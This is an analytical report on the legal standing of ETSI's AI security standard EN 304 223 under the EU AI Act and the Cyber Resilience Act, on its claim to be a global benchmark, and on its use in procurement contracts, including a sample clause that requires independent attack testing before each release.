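Under EU law, when a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees with this "presumption of conformity" has to show why. A company that follows any other standard has to make its own case that its product meets the law.

This presumption depends on a request from the Commission and a citation in the Official Journal, so ETSI cannot create it alone. ETSI (2025) acknowledges in TR 104 065, which maps its work to the AI Act, that the Commission addressed its request for that Act to CEN and CENELEC, and that ETSI's own committee started no standards in response. Estonia's catalogue lists the EU directives or regulations that each standard supports, and its entry for ETSI's standard is "None". A national catalogue is only indirect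 evidence about the Official Journal, but without a request there would be no basis for a citation.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. EN 304 223 also has "EN" in its name and went to a national vote, but following it does not give rise to that presumption.

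The 30 September 2026 deadline for national adoption bound standards bodies, not companies. Serbia's standards body adopted ETSI's standard on 31 March, but a company in Belgrade can still ignore it. The trade article *Meeting new ETSI standard AI security* (AI News, 2026) blurs this distinction by describing the provisions as requirements that enterprises "must integrate into governance frameworks". A company has to meet them only if it claims conformity or has promised it to somebody.

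### The AI Act's own cybersecurity standard

CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, EN 18282. The British Standards Institution issued a draft for comment, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), on 7 May 2026. No final version appears to have been published since then.

| | EN 304 223 | EN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | ETSI's committee on securing AI | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC |
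| Reason for the work | A proposal by ETSI's members, based on the UK code | The Commission's request for the AI Act |
| Latest known stage | Published in December 2025 | Draft for comment in May 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | Only if the Commission cites the final version |

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU should therefore plan to use EN 18282 once it is finished. Work done for EN 304 223 will still help, since an asset inventory or a tested recovery plan is useful under any security standard. But the company will have to compare the two texts requirement by requirement, and it can't do that reliably while EN 18282 is a draft.

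The Act's timetable has also been unsettled. ETSI's mapping gives the original dates: 2 February 2025 for the ban on certain practices, 2 August 2026 for most of the Act, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. A provider should therefore take its date from the current text of the Act rather than from ETSI's mapping.

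ETSI says harmonised standards should be available before the duties they support take effect. Both EN 18286 and EN 18282 are late relative to the original date of August 2026. Companies therefore have a practical reason to use EN 304 223 in the meantime, as long as they don't mistake it for the missing harmonised standard.

### What ETSI's mapping claims and concedes

ETSI's TR 104 065 describes the baseline requirements as intended to ensure that their users can prepare products "to conform to any applicable regulation including the AI Act". It matches each of the 13 principles to one or more articles of the Act, and calls Principle 2, on secure design, much more detailed than Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

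The claim about detail is fair, since EN 304 223 specifies who must assess, document and approve what, while Article 15 mostly describes a result. But detailed instructions can still omit something the Act requires. The last column of the table below gives one example for each article.

| Duty for high-risk systems | A principle that ETSI matches to it | What a company could lack while conforming to EN 304 223 |
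|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | 3, threats and risks | An analysis of harm to health or fundamental rights that no attacker caused |
| Article 10, data governance | 8, documentation | Evidence that the training data meet the Act's quality criteria |
| Article 14, effective human oversight | 4, human responsibility | Human oversight, which 5.1.4-1 only recommends |
| Article 15, an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity | 2, secure design | A stated level, since 5.1.2-2 has no pass mark |
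| Article 72, monitoring after sale | 12, monitoring | Any analysis of the logs, which 5.4.2-2 only recommends |

The row on Article 14 is the clearest case. That article requires the provider of a high-risk recruitment system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under EN 304 223, the same provider could decide that human oversight is not one of its risk controls, record a departure from 5.1.4-1, and still conform. ETSI matched whole principles to articles, so its table doesn't show which provisions are mandatory.

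ETSI concedes much of this, calling the mapping "indicative" and warning that a match does not give complete assurance of conformity with the article. It describes metrics for robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest", effectively admitting that it had not settled on any. It also notes that its AI documents do not specifically cover the Act's duty to keep records for ten years. These concessions matter more to an assessor than the table, because they rule out using the table as evidence of legal compliance.

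TR 104 065 also suggests two ways the baseline requirements could support the Act without becoming a harmonised standard. The first is for the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC to cite ETSI's specifications. ETSI sees no obstacle to this, and the two bodies send experts to each other's meetings. If EN 18282 cited some of the baseline provisions as requirements, companies relying on EN 18282 would have to meet those too. The second is a voluntary code of conduct, which Article 95 encourages. This option suits EN 304 223 better, because a code can include advice and doesn't have to define exactly what counts as meeting each provision.

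### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU and takes full effect in December 2027. It applies to AI in these products, such as a classifier in antivirus software or a chatbot in a connected toy. It can also cover cloud services that a product needs to work. The fraud detection company's hosted service is probably not a product under the Act, but the copy it supplies to the fifteenth bank could well be.

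Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that are also high-risk systems under the AI Act. If a manufacturer meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and shows in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the necessary level of protection, the manufacturer is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too. For these products, standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act may help more than EN 304 223.

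The first of these standards came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The published standard sets general principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. ETSI has drafted 17 more, each for one category of product, such as browsers, firewalls, password managers and toys. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists all 17 categories, and none is AI as such. There is no sign that any of these standards uses EN 304 223, which is also an ETSI standard.

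The European Commission has not filled this gap elsewhere. Under its July *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission intends to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate AI models before they go on sale and to set up a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI, according to a web page summary updated on 24 November 2026. The summary does not mention standards. The platform could eventually give assessors better evidence about attacks, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

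### The case for a global benchmark

ETSI and the UK government see EN 304 223 as a global benchmark. Their best argument is that AI supply chains cross borders. A hospital in Leeds may use a chatbot built in Warsaw on a model trained in California. If each country wrote its own rules, the chatbot's builder would have to show the same precautions three times.

Some evidence suggests that others accept the text. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the standards bodies of more than 30 European countries were consulted, and that ETSI has mapped the requirements to a NIST cybersecurity profile for AI and to Singapore's AI security guidelines. A mapping makes it easier for a company to reuse its evidence abroad, but it does not show that American or Singaporean authorities accept conformity with EN 304 223 in place of their own guidance.

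National adoption is also weak evidence of use, because national standards bodies had to adopt the standard once it had passed the vote. Better evidence would be the number of companies that have completed an assessment or of tenders that call for one, but there seem to be no public figures for either. One online shop displays a "Get Certified" advertisement with the names of certification bodies beside the Slovenian edition of EN 304 223, but this does not show that any of them offers certification against the standard.

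ETSI also argues that European Standard status brings "alignment with European legislation". EN 304 223 and the AI Act do align in subject matter, since both deal with risk, testing and oversight, but ETSI's phrase is not a claim about legal effect. So far, the case for the standard as a global benchmark rests on good access to the text and wide formal adoption, and there is little evidence of how many companies use it.

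### The standard as contract language

A more modest view is that EN 304 223 gives buyers and suppliers a common language. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by the UK official Hall, lists supplier requirements, procurement, audits and due diligence among the standard's uses. Two companies can already agree to use the standard without regulators or worldwide acceptance.

European Standard status is particularly helpful in public contracts. EU procurement law lets public buyers define their requirements by citing standards, and puts national versions of European Standards first in the order of preference. A city council in Estonia can therefore cite the Estonian edition of EN 304 223 in a tender instead of writing its own list of AI precautions. It must add "or equivalent", so a supplier can offer other evidence of the same level of security.

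Hall also calls the requirements "clear" and "testable". That holds for the provision on hashes but not for the duty to withstand attacks. A contract can supply what is missing, because the parties can set their own pass mark and can turn advice into a duty. The hospital's contract with the firm that built its chatbot might include this clause:

"The supplier shall meet every mandatory provision of EN 304 223 V2.1.1 that applies to a Developer. It shall also treat provisions 5.2.5-2.1 and 5.2.5-4 as mandatory. Before each release, independent testers shall make at least 300 separate attempts, of kinds agreed with the hospital, to obtain another patient's details. The supplier shall not release a version if any attempt succeeds."

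The clause specifies the edition and the role, and makes independent testing and the evaluation of outputs compulsory. It also sets a criterion for applying 5.1.2-2 to the attack that worries the hospital most. A contract that required only "compliance with EN 304 223" would leave these points open to dispute after an incident.

A supplier that makes a false claim also takes a legal risk. If the hospital relied on the claim when it signed the contract, it may be able to seek damages or end the contract, depending on the applicable law. The risk is greater for precise claims, because a court can more easily find "we tested version 4.2 in March" false than "we take AI security seriously". This gives customers a reason to ask for precise claims.

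Contracts also have limits. A small hospital will probably have to accept the standard terms of the company that runs the language model. Patients usually can't enforce the contract because they are not parties to it. The clause is also useful only if the tests cover the right attacks, since the company could satisfy it with 300 attempts at the wrong one.

Even so, this is the best supported of the three views, because it requires the least of the standard. EN 304 223 works best in allocating duties to Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians, and contracts need that allocation.

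### Overlapping standards and false assurance

One criticism is that there are too many standards. Participants in a workshop on the UK code complained of consultation fatigue and an overwhelming number of simultaneous standards initiatives, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*. The workshop did not attribute remarks to individuals, so it is hard to tell how widely companies share the complaint. But the facts support it, since the maker of a connected toy with high-risk AI might have to consider EN 18286, EN 18282 and the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, and a customer could ask for EN 304 223 as well.

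Participants at the same workshop said that many organisations know little about security risks specific to AI or lack the skills to assess them. A fourth standard won't give a company those skills, and filling in a fourth set of forms takes staff time that could go to testing the system. ETSI's mappings reduce the duplication, but the one for the AI Act only maps whole principles, so each company has to compare the individual provisions itself. Once EN 18282 is final, a table matching all 72 provisions to its requirements would save far more work.

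Customers may also read too much into a claim of conformity. When ETSI (2026) announced the European Standard, its committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, said the work lets organisations have "full confidence" in the security and resilience of AI systems. An assessment against EN 304 223 cannot justify that, because a company can choose its own pass mark for attacks or release a model that failed its security tests.

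This worry rests on the wording of the standard and of such announcements. There is no well-known case of a customer suffering a loss after trusting a claim of conformity with EN 304 223, perhaps because few companies have made one. Better legal backing would not remove the problem. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, questions whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems and finds that its risk classification neglects risks specific to AI.

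A buyer can guard against false assurance without waiting for regulators. If a supplier's brochure claims conformity, the buyer can write the profile of results and the criterion for 5.1.2-2 into the contract. A supplier that has done the work can provide both within a day.
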